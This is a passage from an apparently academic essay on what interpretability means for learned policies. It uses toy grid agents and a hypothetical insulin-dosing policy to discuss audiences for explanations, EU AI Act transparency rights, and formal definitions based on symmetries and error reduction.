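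If Ines and Tom agree on the purpose, the standard and the metric but still give different verdicts, one of them may be wrong about what engineers like them can do with the tree, which an experiment could show. Or they may be less alike than "equally skilled" suggests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the best explanation depends on a person's existing concepts and expectations and on the kinds of explanation they find easy, and two engineers with the same qualifications can differ in all of these. If neither is the case, they only prefer different formats, as some people prefer a map to written directions. That preference is a matter of opinion, and it does no harm as long as nobody reports it as a finding about the tree.

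The third case counts most directly against the opinion claim. A user watches the five-clip summary from earlier, in which the short-sighted agent always takes the large treasure. She says the agent is perfectly clear to her and that it goes for the large treasure. A researcher then shows her 20 starting cells, ten from columns 1 and 2 and ten from the others, and asks which treasure the agent will take from each. She answers "the large one" every time and gets ten right, the number she could expect to get by tossing a coin.

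The researcher can be wrong about whether the agent is interpretable to her, so interpretability is not a matter of opinion. For her, the agent lacks what Zhou and Danks call "normative" intelligibility, which a system has or lacks regardless of whether anyone believes it to be intelligible. They note that how a system appears to someone depends on things like attention and past experience. Experiments discussed in a later section confirm that people's sense of understanding may not match their test results.

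Her confidence would matter if the clips were meant to reassure her. Even then, the researcher would be measuring whether they did, which is a fact, and should describe the result as reassurance.

### What stays the same for every audience

Some philosophers want to define at least part of the subject without reference to an audience. They draw on the first philosophers of scientific explanation, such as Carl Hempel and Wesley Salmon, who, according to Páez, treated understanding as a psychological by-product that a theory of explanation could ignore.

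Erasmus and colleagues apply this distinction to neural networks. On one traditional account, an explanation of an event is a valid deduction of it from general laws and particular facts. For the tiny network, the laws are its formulas and the rule that the highest score wins, and the particular fact is that the agent is in column 2. It follows that the agent goes left. The same kind of deduction would work for a network with a million weights, though it would be far longer. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity makes the explanation harder to understand but never makes a network less *explainable*.

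They acknowledge that this forces them to count many bad or unsatisfying explanations as explanations. It also makes methods harder to compare, because if every network is explainable, however complex, explainability cannot be used to rank them. They have to be ranked by how understandable their explanations are, which again depends on the audience.

Páez starts from the same tradition and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that scientific explanations must be true, and that nobody has the access to an opaque network that a true explanation of its decisions would require. He therefore proposes aiming for understanding instead of explanation, since understanding can rest partly on falsehoods, as when physicists learn from idealised models. He argues partly that deep networks are stochastic, because developers introduce randomness when they select data and train and evaluate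 the network. But randomness in training affects which network the developer ends up with, and does not normally affect what the finished network computes from a given input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe neural networks as deterministic functions, and even a stochastic policy computes its probabilities in a fixed way before it draws an action. Erasmus and colleagues identify the real obstacle, which is that the true explanation exists but is too long for anyone to follow.

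Páez is right, though, that an account can be useful without being true in every detail, so we need to say which falsehoods are acceptable. He describes a moderate position that requires only the central claims to be true. The false story about the cautious agent fails that standard because the danger at its centre does not exist. The one-test tree is harder to judge because it is right about most cells but wrong about the one thing a developer needs to know.

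Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine a relative standard with a fixed one. They call explanations *theory-laden*, because the best one depends on the reader's concepts and expectations, and *value-laden*, because it depends on what the reader wants to do with it. Someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour can use a rougher explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety. They also define *explanatory faithfulness*, the extent to which the steps of an explanation match the network's own intermediate results, which does not depend on the reader. If an explanation of the tiny network starts by measuring how far the agent is to the right or left of the middle, that step matches the hidden values h₁ and h₂. The three-test tree gives the same actions but has nothing that corresponds to these values.

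This leaves open which intermediate results an explanation should match. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's activity into separate features, get more or fewer features depending on the settings they choose. Williams and colleagues argue that this variation, which many see as a defect of the tool, is a defect only if there is a single correct answer. They add that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level.

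There are two correct ways to describe even the tiny network. One uses its units, h₁ and h₂. The other uses the quantities its scores depend on, which are h₂ and the agent's distance from the middle of the grid, |c − 3.5|. That distance equals h₁ + h₂, the network's score for "down". So even faithfulness is partly relative, because someone has to choose the level of description, and their purpose will usually guide the choice. Once they have chosen, whether the explanation matches the network at that level doesn't depend on the reader.

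### Objections to making explanation relative

Páez complains that theories that make explanation itself depend on context lack "any sort of objectivity". Nyrup and Robinson hold such a theory, and they address the strongest form of the objection, which is that if any purpose will do, it seems that anything can be a good explanation. In their example, an AI system predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma, and the relatives ask why. If the only purpose is to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, whether or not it is true, and they believe in astrology, then the position of the stars would be a good explanation.

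Nyrup and Robinson accept that an astrological explanation can be good for the purpose of giving relatives a coherent story, and they try to show that this conclusion is harmless. The explanation need not be good for any other purpose, and people hardly ever want coherence alone. If the relatives also want the truth, it fails. A critic can also object to the purpose itself, arguing that giving relatives a comforting story is paternalistic and possibly manipulative when medical ethics requires truthful information. Nyrup and Robinson think this is a better criticism than disputing whether astrology counts as an explanation, because it makes the moral disagreement explicit.

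Their reply answers the charge that there is no objective standard, since whether the stars help someone predict a patient's recovery has a definite answer. On this theory, truth counts only if the purpose requires it, so researchers who want truth to count have to write it into the purpose. But in practice many papers never state a purpose, and such a paper could call the false story about the cautious agent a good explanation without adding "for predicting moves on this grid".

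Another worry is that if understanding depends on each person's concepts and expectations, a comparison could apply to only one person at one time. Zhou and Danks answer that people's goals in relation to a system fall into a few broad types, so only a few kinds of intelligibility are needed. For example, a person affected by a system mainly needs to know how its output would change if the input were different. If the output is x² − y², an engineer who has to modify the system needs to know whether it squares the two numbers and subtracts, or multiplies x + y by x − y, but the affected person does not.

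This limits the number of purposes, but people who share a purpose can still differ in background knowledge. The practical remedy is to test a group and report how much its members differ. If most engineers in a study do better with the program and a few do better with the tree, that split is still a finding about engineers, and it is more informative than an average.

Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2019), makes a more radical objection. According to Erasmus and colleagues, she thinks the search for a definition is misguided because it treats every problem with opaque systems as a problem of making them more transparent, when there are other solutions. Nyrup and Robinson describe a case that fits her view, a tool for detecting sepsis built by Sendak and colleagues. The clinicians who used it did not care why a patient had sepsis, because the treatment would be the same. They wanted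 to know what data the tool used, how its makers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. Much of the trust in the tool came from how its makers set up the teams around it, for example by involving clinicians in development.

Erasmus and colleagues find her point about other solutions compelling, but reply that it gives no reason to stop defining "interpretability", especially while people confuse it with related terms. That seems right, but her objection is still a useful warning to anyone who compares explanation methods only with each other, and not with a solution that involves no explanation. If developers could find the short-sighted agent's fault fastest by reading its configuration file, where the discount factor is listed as 0.3, using even the best of six explanation methods would waste their time.

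### What each sense requires of a comparison

None of the arguments above supports the claim that interpretability is a matter of opinion, and the user who got ten answers right out of 20 counts against it. If the claim were true, comparisons of methods could only count how many people like trees and how many like clips, and no result could show that anyone was wrong.

Dependence on audience and purpose is less of a problem, because a researcher can deal with it by naming both. Nyrup and Robinson show why this matters, using a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness. Song and colleagues, who built the model, said it had "good interpretability". It is a linear function of nine inputs, including activity in known brain areas, and they could relate some of these areas to earlier research. Nyrup and Robinson object that no one can assess the claim until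 someone says what the model has to be interpretable for. They find it plausible that neuroscientists can use the model in further research. That does not settle whether a hospital can use the same nine inputs to decide whether to adopt the model, or whether a doctor can use them to reason about a patient.

Naming a purpose does not show that it was the right one to choose. Nyrup and Robinson leave that question to moral argument, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that researchers can keep their values out of it. They compare research on the inner workings of AI models with climate science and public health, where what researchers hope to achieve affects what they study and how much evidence they demand. Even if values are just opinions, only the choice of purpose becomes a matter of opinion. Ines may think that repairing agents matters more than predicting them, and Tom may think the opposite,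 but they can still agree on how well the tree serves each purpose.

The value judgement becomes a problem when a researcher makes it without saying so, for instance by averaging the results of several tests into one score. An average gives each test a weight, even if nobody chose it deliberately. If volunteers predict better with the tree and developers find the fault faster with the program, either can score higher, depending on the weights. The researcher therefore has to state the weights and report the separate results, so that readers with other priorities can apply their own weights.

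## Who wants an explanation of a learned policy, and for what

To name an audience and a purpose, a researcher needs to know which ones occur in practice. Tomsett and colleagues list six roles around a machine-learning system:

- *Creators* build the system or own the intellectual property in it.
- *Operators* enter its inputs and receive its outputs.
- *Executors* make decisions that draw on those outputs.
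- *Decision-subjects* bear the consequences of the decisions.
- *Data-subjects* are the people whose personal data went into the training.
- *Examiners* audit or investigate the system.

One person can have several roles. For example, a driver who plans a route on a phone is operator, executor and decision-subject at once.

### A policy that recommends insulin

Suppose a hospital uses a learned policy that recommends each patient's insulin dose every hour. The state consists of blood sugar readings, kidney function, earlier doses and what the patient reports eating. In training, the agent gained 1 point for every hour blood sugar stayed in the safe range and lost 50 for a dangerous low. The developers set the discount factor to 0.3 by mistake.

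A large dose would bring a certain patient into the safe range an hour sooner than a small one, but it also carries a 10% risk of a dangerous low four hours later. If the extra safe hour is the next one, the agent values it at 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and the risk at 0.3⁴ × 0.1 × 50, or about 0.04, so it recommends the large dose. With γ = 0.99, the values would be 0.99 and 4.80, and it would recommend the small dose.

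The table applies the six roles to this policy. The roles and their general aims come from Tomsett and colleagues, while the explanations and tests are suggestions for this example.

| Role | In the hospital | Question | Explanation that could answer it | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | The software company and its developers | Why do some recommended doses end in dangerous lows? | Reward decomposition, with one bar for safe hours and one for lows | They find the discount factor and correct it |
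| Operator | A nurse | Have I entered what the policy needs? | The inputs on which this dose depends most | The nurse notices a wrong or missing entry |
| Executor | A doctor | Should I follow this recommendation? | The benefits and risks of this dose and of a smaller one | The doctor follows good recommendations and rejects bad ones |
| Decision-subject | The patient | Why did I get this dose, and can I object? | What would have led to a different dose | The patient spots an error and has it corrected |
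| Data-subject | A former patient | What happens if I withdraw my records? | A description of the training data and of when the company retrains | The former patient can foresee the effect of withdrawing |
| Examiner | A medical regulator | Why did the policy recommend this dose that night? | The policy as it was that night, open to "what if" questions | The regulator reproduces the recommendation and finds its cause |

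Testing an explanation by whether doctors accept more recommendations can mislead the researcher, because higher acceptance harms patients whenever the policy is short-sighted. It is also unclear whether the doctor is the executor. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about a similar case, because the doctor is responsible for the treatment but the patient ultimately decides whether to have it.

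The former patient's needs differ from everyone else's because data-subjects never see the system's outputs unless they also operate it. None of the six kinds of method from the first section would help. For example, a decision tree that reproduces every dose contains no information about whose records the company used. A former patient who is considering asking for a record to be deleted may also want to know that deletion changes nothing in a neural network until someone retrains it.

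Two audiences may each know something the other doesn't, unlike the chess master and the novice. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a man who has lung problems and lives near a waste incinerator. Someone who knows where he lives needs to hear that particles from the incinerator can damage the lungs, while someone who knows about the particles needs to hear where he lives. In the hospital, a developer may know that the discount factor is 0.3 but not that insulin can cause low blood sugar hours after the dose. The doctor knows how insulin works but may never have heard of a discount factor. One text of fixed length therefore can't be the most informative for both.

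Krajna and colleagues list four uses of explanations: justifying a decision, monitoring and debugging a system, improving it, and discovering something new, as when a chess player learns from a program that plays better than people. None of the six roles is defined by discovery. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) argue that when AI systems no longer need people's help to catch errors, people will still have reasons to understand a task, including curiosity and the need to decide what they want. Their argument is conceptual and rests on two hypothetical cases, but it implies a separate test for the hospital. If doctors are supposed to learn from a good policy, the researcher has to check whether they choose better doses once the policy is switched off.

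### Where the aims conflict

The same explanation can help one person contest a decision and another manipulate it. Tomsett and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who wants to know how to get a better risk score, while the lender fears that applicants will use this knowledge to manipulate their scores. In the hospital, the explanation might be that the patient received 8 units because the record showed a full meal, and would have received 5 for half a meal. A patient who ate only half can have the record corrected, but a patient who dislikes injections can learn from the same explanation to report half a meal next time. Rewording the explanation wouldn't prevent this misuse, because both patients rely on knowing how the reported meal affects the dose.

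This conflict arises only for inputs that people can misreport. Patients can't change a blood test result by lying, so an explanation that cites one is hard to abuse. An applicant who pays off a debt after reading an explanation hasn't cheated if the debt was a real risk. When people can misreport an input, the hospital or lender can sometimes check it instead of withholding the explanation.

Explanations can also expose trade secrets. An examiner would benefit from a decision tree that chooses almost the same doses as the company's network, but a competitor could sell that tree as a product. The more faithfully a surrogate policy reproduces the original, the more it reveals. Tomsett and colleagues suggest giving each role a different level of access, for instance by showing the system's inner workings only to its creators. They also say that the owners will ultimately decide how much to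 reveal, which means that one party to the conflict will settle it unless a regulator intervenes.

Explanations can also expose data-subjects. A doctor might find it helpful to see three earlier patients whom the policy treated similarly, but those patients may not want their cases shown. A summary made of clips from training data would raise the same objection, though using simulated patients instead might avoid it.

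Examiners may have to investigate a dose months after the patient received it, so they need the policy and the explanation as they were at the time. Keeping both is harder in reinforcement learning than elsewhere, and Tomsett and colleagues point out that it could be very costly, because some systems continue to update their models in response to feedback. If the insulin policy kept learning, a tree extracted in June would describe the June policy, even if the examiner asked about a dose in January. The hospital would have to keep every version of the policy it had used. It would also have to store the explanations, or at least the random choices made in producing them, because a method that relies on sampling can give a different answer when rerun.

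### Experiments with different audiences

The clearest evidence that the same explanation can help one audience and hurt another comes from a study in Minecraft, a game in which players collect materials and build things. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), Paleja and colleagues had people work alongside a computer-controlled robot they could not talk to. In some conditions, a panel next to the game showed how the robot chose its actions. This information helped novices, although it also burdened them. Experts performed worse with it, apparently because the panel distracted them more than it helped.

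A researcher who recruited only novices would have concluded that the panel helps, while one who recruited only experts would have concluded that it does harm. In a mixed group, the average effect could have been positive, negative or close to zero, depending on the proportions. Experts may still benefit from explanations in other settings, because these experts had to read the panel while they played, whereas a developer can study a policy without playing at the same time.

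Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, kept the evidence fixed and changed only how it was written up. They trained models to predict diabetes and strokes, then explained individual cases with SHAP, a method that assigns each input a share of the prediction. Language models turned each explanation into one text for patients, one for clinicians and one for data scientists. For each case and audience, three other language models ranked 14 texts, including some from simpler systems and some written for no particular audience.

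The researchers converted the rankings into scores. An average text scores 0, and a text that scores +1 would win about 73% of comparisons with it. The text for patients scored +6.27 when the judges ranked for patients and −4.88 when they ranked for data scientists. This means it would beat an average text more than 99% of the time when judged for patients, but less than 1% of the time when judged for data scientists. Most of the texts written for no particular audience scored near the average for all three audiences.

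The text for patients differed in content as well as tone. It left out the raw values and moved inputs that a patient can change, such as body mass index, up the list by 0.62 places on average, while inputs that a patient cannot change, such as age, dropped by 0.31. The judges for patients preferred this text, but it was the least faithful of the three versions. When another language model tried to work out from the text whether each input raised or lowered the prediction, it agreed with SHAP about 70% of the time, compared with 100% for the other two versions. Writing for patients doesn't have to reduce faithfulness this much, since a simpler system that only told a language model to write for them scored about 99% on the same measure, although the judges liked its texts less.

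These rankings are language models' judgments of what patients and data scientists prefer, and may partly reflect stereotypes. The models' rankings for clinicians also agreed poorly with one another. Musicco and colleagues did survey 15 people, five from each audience, but each group rated only the texts written for it. Clinicians gave theirs 4.7 out of 5 for understandability and 4.1 for trust, while patients gave theirs 4.2 and 3.0. No patient rated a text written for data scientists, so the survey can't confirm that people's rankings would reverse as the models' did.

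Other studies suggest the same but don't settle the matter. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which people without machine-learning expertise mainly used surrogate models of the whole system, while machine-learning experts looked at the individual processing steps and their intermediate results. Only the experts came to understand the learning process better. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) had ten novices and ten experts try three explanation methods, but it set out to measure how usable the tool was and how satisfied people were, not whether either group could do more with the explanations.

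Comparisons between audiences are rare in reinforcement learning. Saulières found that only 55 of 238 works had tested their method on users, and a user study need not compare audiences. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), for instance, randomly assigned 70 people to see either explanations of an agent's failures or no explanations, and asked them to identify the causes of the failures. The explanations were meant for people without AI expertise, so the study had no expert group. It can show whether the explanations help their intended audience, but not whether a developer would need something else.

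### Who uses explanations in practice

Researchers often justify explanations as a help to the people affected by decisions, but the people who build the systems seem to use them more. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt and colleagues held about twenty interviews with data scientists who did not yet use explanation methods, asking what they hoped to gain from them. In a second set of interviews, they asked companies, research institutes and civil-society groups how these organizations had deployed explanations. Most deployments served machine-learning engineers debugging their own models, and few reached the people affected by the models' outputs.

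Even engineers may manage without specialised methods. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) reports interviews with people who build news recommendation systems. No organisation said explicitly that it used explainability algorithms for any purpose. Three had an internal dashboard for monitoring and communicating changes to the recommender. When something went wrong, some engineers picked a few users and looked at what they and similar users had read. Two organisations said they would not show explanations to outsiders, and one interviewee doubted that users wanted them.

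Neither set of interviews was specifically about reinforcement learning, and neither shows that decision-subjects have no use for explanations. Organisations decide what to deploy, and a newspaper or a bank gains more from a working model than from complaints by people who understand its decisions. The interviews do suggest that developers have another alternative to explanation methods besides reading the configuration file, which is to examine individual cases. For the insulin policy, a developer could check the records of ten patients who had dangerously low blood sugar and see that each had received a large dose a few hours earlier.

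### Whose understanding EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives two audiences a legal claim to understanding, whether or not the system's owner wants to provide it. Article 13 protects *deployers*, the organisations that use a high-risk AI system. The provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions they can understand. In the example, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the hospital, which employs both the operators and the executors.

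Article 86 lets people affected by a decision demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision affects them significantly, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A deployer might be able to explain these without describing the network at all, and even a technically perfect description of the network might not be enough. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

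The insulin patient would probably not have this right. Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement, except those for critical infrastructure. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) places medical devices under Annex I. The hospital could therefore insist on understandable instructions for the policy, but the patient would have to rely on other laws. A loan applicant is better protected because Annex III covers creditworthiness.

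In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's duties. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The date for Article 86 is less clear. The amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, makes the Act applicable from 2 August 2026 with some exceptions, and the chapter containing Article 86 is not one of them. Formally, then, the right already exists. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A bank that received a request before then could argue that its system was not yet legally high-risk.

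The 2026 regulation also covers examiners. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation about a system from market supervision authorities "in accessible language and machine-readable format". This wording allows for both human readers and software.

### Language models as readers

Tomsett and colleagues expected people to fill most of their roles, but added that machines might increasingly do so. Language models have now begun to take on some of the creator's work. In the benchmark by Rachum and colleagues, which a later section describes, a language model receives an explanation of a faulty agent and has to repair the fault. Musicco and colleagues use a language model to find mistakes in explanations. In one case, a draft explanation listed a patient's high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a predicted stroke, although both had pushed the prediction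 away from stroke. The reviewing model found the error by comparing the draft with the SHAP values, and sent the draft back for revision.

A language model reading an explanation has different needs from a doctor or a developer. A table of action values for ten thousand states would be useless to a doctor on a night shift, but a language model might find from it that the policy gives little weight to a low four hours away. The length of an explanation matters a great deal to people and may matter much less to a language model, though a false explanation could still mislead it.

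If the language model finds the wrong discount factor and corrects it, the explanation has served its purpose, even if nobody at the company understands what was wrong. Zhu and colleagues insist that an AI system can understand something without a person understanding it as a result. The corrected policy would be safer for patients, but the doctor would be no better at judging its next recommendation, and the company could not tell a regulator why the earlier doses were too large. A researcher who uses a language model as a cheap substitute for human developers therefore has to show separately that the same explanations help developers.

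## Attempts at one formal definition

The insulin policy had six audiences with different questions. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a single definition of interpretability can serve such varied audiences, provided it is mathematical. They blame much of the field's disagreement on informal definitions, which give researchers no rules for building an interpretable model or for checking whether they have one.

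They propose defining interpretability through *symmetries*. A symmetry is a change that leaves something as it was, as a quarter turn leaves a square looking the same. Their four symmetries describe what should stay the same when someone simplifies a model or translates it into a user's terms. A model is interpretable for that user if it has all four.

### Two routes to one answer

*Inference equivariance* formalises the idea that a user can predict what a model will do. It was inspired by *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), which treats the human as an outside observer with a vocabulary of concepts. The user can reach an answer by two routes. On one, she translates the input into her own terms and applies her own mental model. On the other, the machine's model runs first and she translates its output. The symmetry holds if both routes lead to the same answer for every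 input. If f is the machine's model, g the user's mental model and τ the translation, then

g(τ(x)) = τ(f(x)) for every input x.

For the short-sighted agent (γ = 0.3), let x be the starting cell and f(x) the treasure the agent takes. The translation turns a cell into dS and dL, the number of steps to the small and the large treasure. Anna thinks the agent goes to the nearest treasure. Ben thinks it goes to the large treasure unless the small one is at least two steps closer.

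| Starting column | dL − dS | Agent takes | Anna predicts | Ben predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | small | small | small |
| 2 | 3 | small | small | small |
| 3 | 1 | large | **small** | large |
| 4 | −1 | large | large | large |
| 5 | −3 | large | large | large |
| 6 | −5 | large | large | large |

Anna is wrong only in the 6 of 34 cells where the large treasure is exactly one step farther. But the two routes have to agree everywhere, so the policy passes with Ben's mental model and fails with Anna's.

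Strictly, the definition requires only that some model in Anna's *hypothesis space*, the set of mental models she is able to hold, would make the routes agree. She need not hold that model now. If she could learn Ben's rule, the policy has the symmetry for her even while she predicts it wrongly. The policy lacks the symmetry for her if, say, she can only take in which treasure is nearer. The small treasure is nearer in columns 1, 2 and 3, yet the agent behaves differently in column 3, so no rule based only on which treasure is nearer can be right.

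### Why correct predictions are not enough

Barbiero and colleagues say that being able to predict a model's outputs is essential for interpretability but not sufficient. They add three symmetries, one for each problem that this ability leaves unsolved.

One problem is that nobody can check every input. A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. (They write that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is wrong, since the usual estimate is around 10⁸⁰, but 10³⁰ is hopeless enough.) *Information invariance* therefore requires that the model could work from a much smaller summary of the input and lose nothing that matters for the output. If X is the input, Y the output and Z the summary, the requirement is

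I(Y; X | Z) = 0 and H(Z) ≪ H(X).

The first part means that someone who knows Z learns nothing more about Y from X, and the second means that Z contains far fewer bits than X. A starting cell drawn at random from the grid contains log₂ 34, or about 5.1, bits. The answer to "is the large treasure at least two steps farther?" contains about 0.9 bits, but it determines which treasure the agent will take.

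This condition is why they exclude feature attribution methods, such as SHAP, which give each part of the input a score. These methods work with the original inputs and do not guarantee that a smaller summary exists with all the relevant information and nothing else. For instance, a saliency map of the grid might highlight the agent's cell without showing that only the column matters.

The translation can also be wrong. *Concept-closure invariance* requires the model's variable and the user's word to apply to the same things. Translating "black" into French as "noir" meets this condition, but translating it as "un" does not. Suppose someone translates "the large treasure is at least two steps farther" as "the large treasure is far away", and the user takes "far away" to mean more than five steps. The agent ignores the large treasure from column 2, row 1, where it is only four steps away,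 but goes for it from column 3, row 6, where it is eight steps away. The condition also excludes decision trees that test individual pixels. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025), a paper on trees that assign treatments, makes a similar point without the mathematics by distinguishing the interpretability of a model from that of its variables.

Finally, a user may predict a model correctly without understanding how it works inside. *Structural invariance* requires the model to have a form the user can reason with. In one of Barbiero and colleagues' examples, a model has two on-off inputs and responds differently when exactly one is on than when neither or both are. A student who can only add up weighted inputs has no mental model that fits, so the model is not interpretable to the student. It is interpretable to a researcher who can also add a correction when both inputs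 are on.

This last condition probably does not solve the problem it was meant for. Forms such as "linear" describe which outputs go with which inputs, and two models can agree on that while working differently. The three-test tree and the tiny network choose the same action in every column, so they pass or fail together unless someone writes out their intermediate steps as separate models. In Barbiero and colleagues' own example, their model multiplies the two inputs while the researcher's takes the maximum, but they count the two as a match because the results are equal.

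The false story about the cautious agent can satisfy the definition for a similar reason. The rule it conveys is correct and simple, and it depends only on the column. The story fails the concept condition if the translation has to cover the word "dangerous", which corresponds to nothing in the agent, but passes if the translation covers only columns and treasures.

### Murphy's denial

Barbiero and colleagues also respond to the view, which they attribute to Murphy (2023), that interpretability has no universal, mathematical definition and never will, because it depends on the user and the task. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* also states that no such definition exists, and uses Miller's wording instead. In the conference talk *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds*, Kim (2021) listed philosophers' successive attempts at a single model of explanation,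 starting with Hempel's, and doubted that anyone would find a single best one "without context".

They reply that three of the four symmetries (all except information invariance) refer explicitly to the user. The definition can therefore account for differences between users and still be universal.

Barbiero and colleagues' formula counts against the claim that no formula can cover everyone, but it doesn't classify any policy until someone specifies the user's concepts and hypothesis space. Barbiero and colleagues agree with Murphy if he meant that no definition can sort policies into interpretable and uninterpretable ones for all users at once. They don't contradict Kim either, since their definition requires someone to supply the context she asks for.

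Unifying the field doesn't require a formal definition. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) describes very different explanation methods as combinations of the same five steps, but keeps the definition of interpretability informal and warns that it is not a measurement scale. Zhong holds that finding out whether the recipient understands an explanation requires observation.

### The Standard Interpretable Model

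A later paper, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), turns the symmetries into a procedure. The researcher states premises about what the user needs, derives symmetries from them, and turns the symmetries into constraints that measure how far a model is from satisfying them. The designer can penalise violations during training, which makes them less likely, or build the constraints into the model, which rules violations out. Different premises lead to different theories, much as changing Euclid's postulates leads to different geometries.

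Their worked-out theory is for a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and it has three premises:

- The model and the user agree on what each concept means.
- The model's output depends only on those concepts.
- The model combines them in ways the user can manage.

A model agrees with a user on a concept if both put cases in the same order, so any change that raises the user's score for the concept must also raise the model's. Suppose the user's concept is how many steps farther away the large treasure is, which in column c is 7 − 2c. The tiny network's hidden value h₂ does not match this concept, because it stays at 0 in columns 4 to 6 while the user's number keeps falling. The difference h₂ − h₁ matches because it equals 3.5 − c, exactly half the user's number. Whether the network agrees with the user therefore depends on which of its quantities the researcher picks.

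Testing models against the constraints can be informative. To test agreement on the word "red", Barbiero and colleagues made copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red and had three models that process both images and text rank them. The rankings deviated significantly from the true order. Two of the models, which had to pick the redder of two pictures, sometimes changed their answer when the pictures swapped places. For one of these, matching each picture to the most similar one in an ordered set of examples restored the correct order without retraining.

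They also tested whether a language model's answers depend on the reasoning it writes out. Their measure runs from 0, where the answer depends only on what the written reasoning captures, to 1, where the answer depends on none of it. Qwen2.5 consistently scored above 0.8.

Even with the premises fixed, people can disagree about whether a model satisfies them. The paper's most prominent claim is that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict, and its main example is a language model with two parts. One part predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from concepts alone, and the other, the *residual*, adds whatever else the network has learned. Barbiero and colleagues count this model as satisfying the second premise. But the residual can change the output while every concept stays the same, so the premise as worded holds only for the first part. With the residual switched off,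 the model predicts text about as badly as a model built from concepts alone, whose perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token) was more than ten times that of an ordinary language model of similar size.

### Understanding as a drop in error

An older proposal leaves the user's mind out of the definition and looks only at results. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *TIP*, define interpretability relative to a *target model*, which may be a person or a simple program. They compare its error on a task before and after it receives information from an explanation method. The method is *δ-interpretable* if

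error after ≤ δ × error before.

The closer δ is to 0, the better. A value above 1 means the target got worse, and they call such a method "interpretable but bad".

They apply this to an earlier study in which 47 students judged from a patient's symptoms whether the patient had a certain disease. Guessing would give an error of 50%. The students were wrong 3% of the time with one kind of rule list, a *decision set*, and 18% of the time with another, a *decision list*, so δ is 3/50 = 0.06 for the first and 18/50 = 0.36 for the second. In a factory, an engineer who read a list of at most four rules found a fault in some gas flows, and the share of usable wafers rose from 80% to 81%. The error fell from 20% to 19%, so δ is 0.95, even though the improvement was worth a lot of money.

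On the grid, δ depends heavily on what the reader believed before. The user who watched the five clips thinks the agent always takes the large treasure, which is wrong in 11 of the 34 cells. If an explanation persuades her that it takes the nearest one, she will be wrong in 6, so δ is 6/11, about 0.55. Anna already believed that the agent takes the nearest treasure, so her δ is 1. If Ben believes the explanation, he goes from no errors to six, and no value of δ is large enough. In U(π, a, p), the target model is the audience a, and the task on which the researcher measures its error is the purpose p.

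As a safeguard, the definition requires the target to stay in the same class of models. An explanation for someone who can use only weighted sums may change the weights but may not require anything more complicated. Dhurandhar and colleagues relax this requirement in one of their examples, in which researchers improved a simple linear model of healthcare costs by adding 19 variables. They admit that the model became more complex in the usual mathematical sense. They still count it as the same class because experts could take in the additions, so in this example the formal condition depends on people's judgement.

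They also don't settle on what the term "interpretable" describes. In their full paper, it describes the explanation method. *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (2017), a shorter version, instead defines the complex model itself as δ-interpretable if some method can draw enough useful information from it. Under that definition, a policy could be interpretable even if every explanation of it produced so far is useless.

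The two formal approaches give opposite results for LIME, a method that scores how much each input, such as a word in a review, contributed to a prediction. Barbiero and colleagues' first paper cites LIME among the attribution methods it excludes. Dhurandhar and colleagues give it a δ of about 0.1, one of the best values in their comparison. In the experiment they use, LIME's error in picking out the words that experts considered important in book reviews was 7.9%, against 82.6% for a random selection. Both definitions are precise, but the first concerns whether a model has a structure that suits the user, and the second concerns whether an explanation improves performance on a task. Precision therefore makes the disagreement easier to see but doesn't resolve it.

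### Policies that act more than once

The main texts of Barbiero and colleagues' two papers don't discuss agents that make a series of decisions. Their definitions still apply to a single decision, because a policy that gives each action a probability in each state is the kind of model they describe. The definitions become harder to apply when the user thinks in terms of where the agent is going.

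Anna and Ben predict treasures, but the policy outputs moves. "Down" leads to the small treasure in column 1 and to the large one in column 6, so nobody can translate the move into a treasure without knowing the state. The example above avoided this by treating a whole episode as one output. Anna then predicts the final treasure correctly from 28 of 34 cells, or 82%. If she predicts each move as the agent makes it, she is wrong only on the first move from column 3. Over one episode from every cell, she gets 126 of the agent's 132 moves right, or 95%. Exact equivariance fails either way, but a researcher who relaxed it to a percentage would have to decide whether to count treasures or moves.

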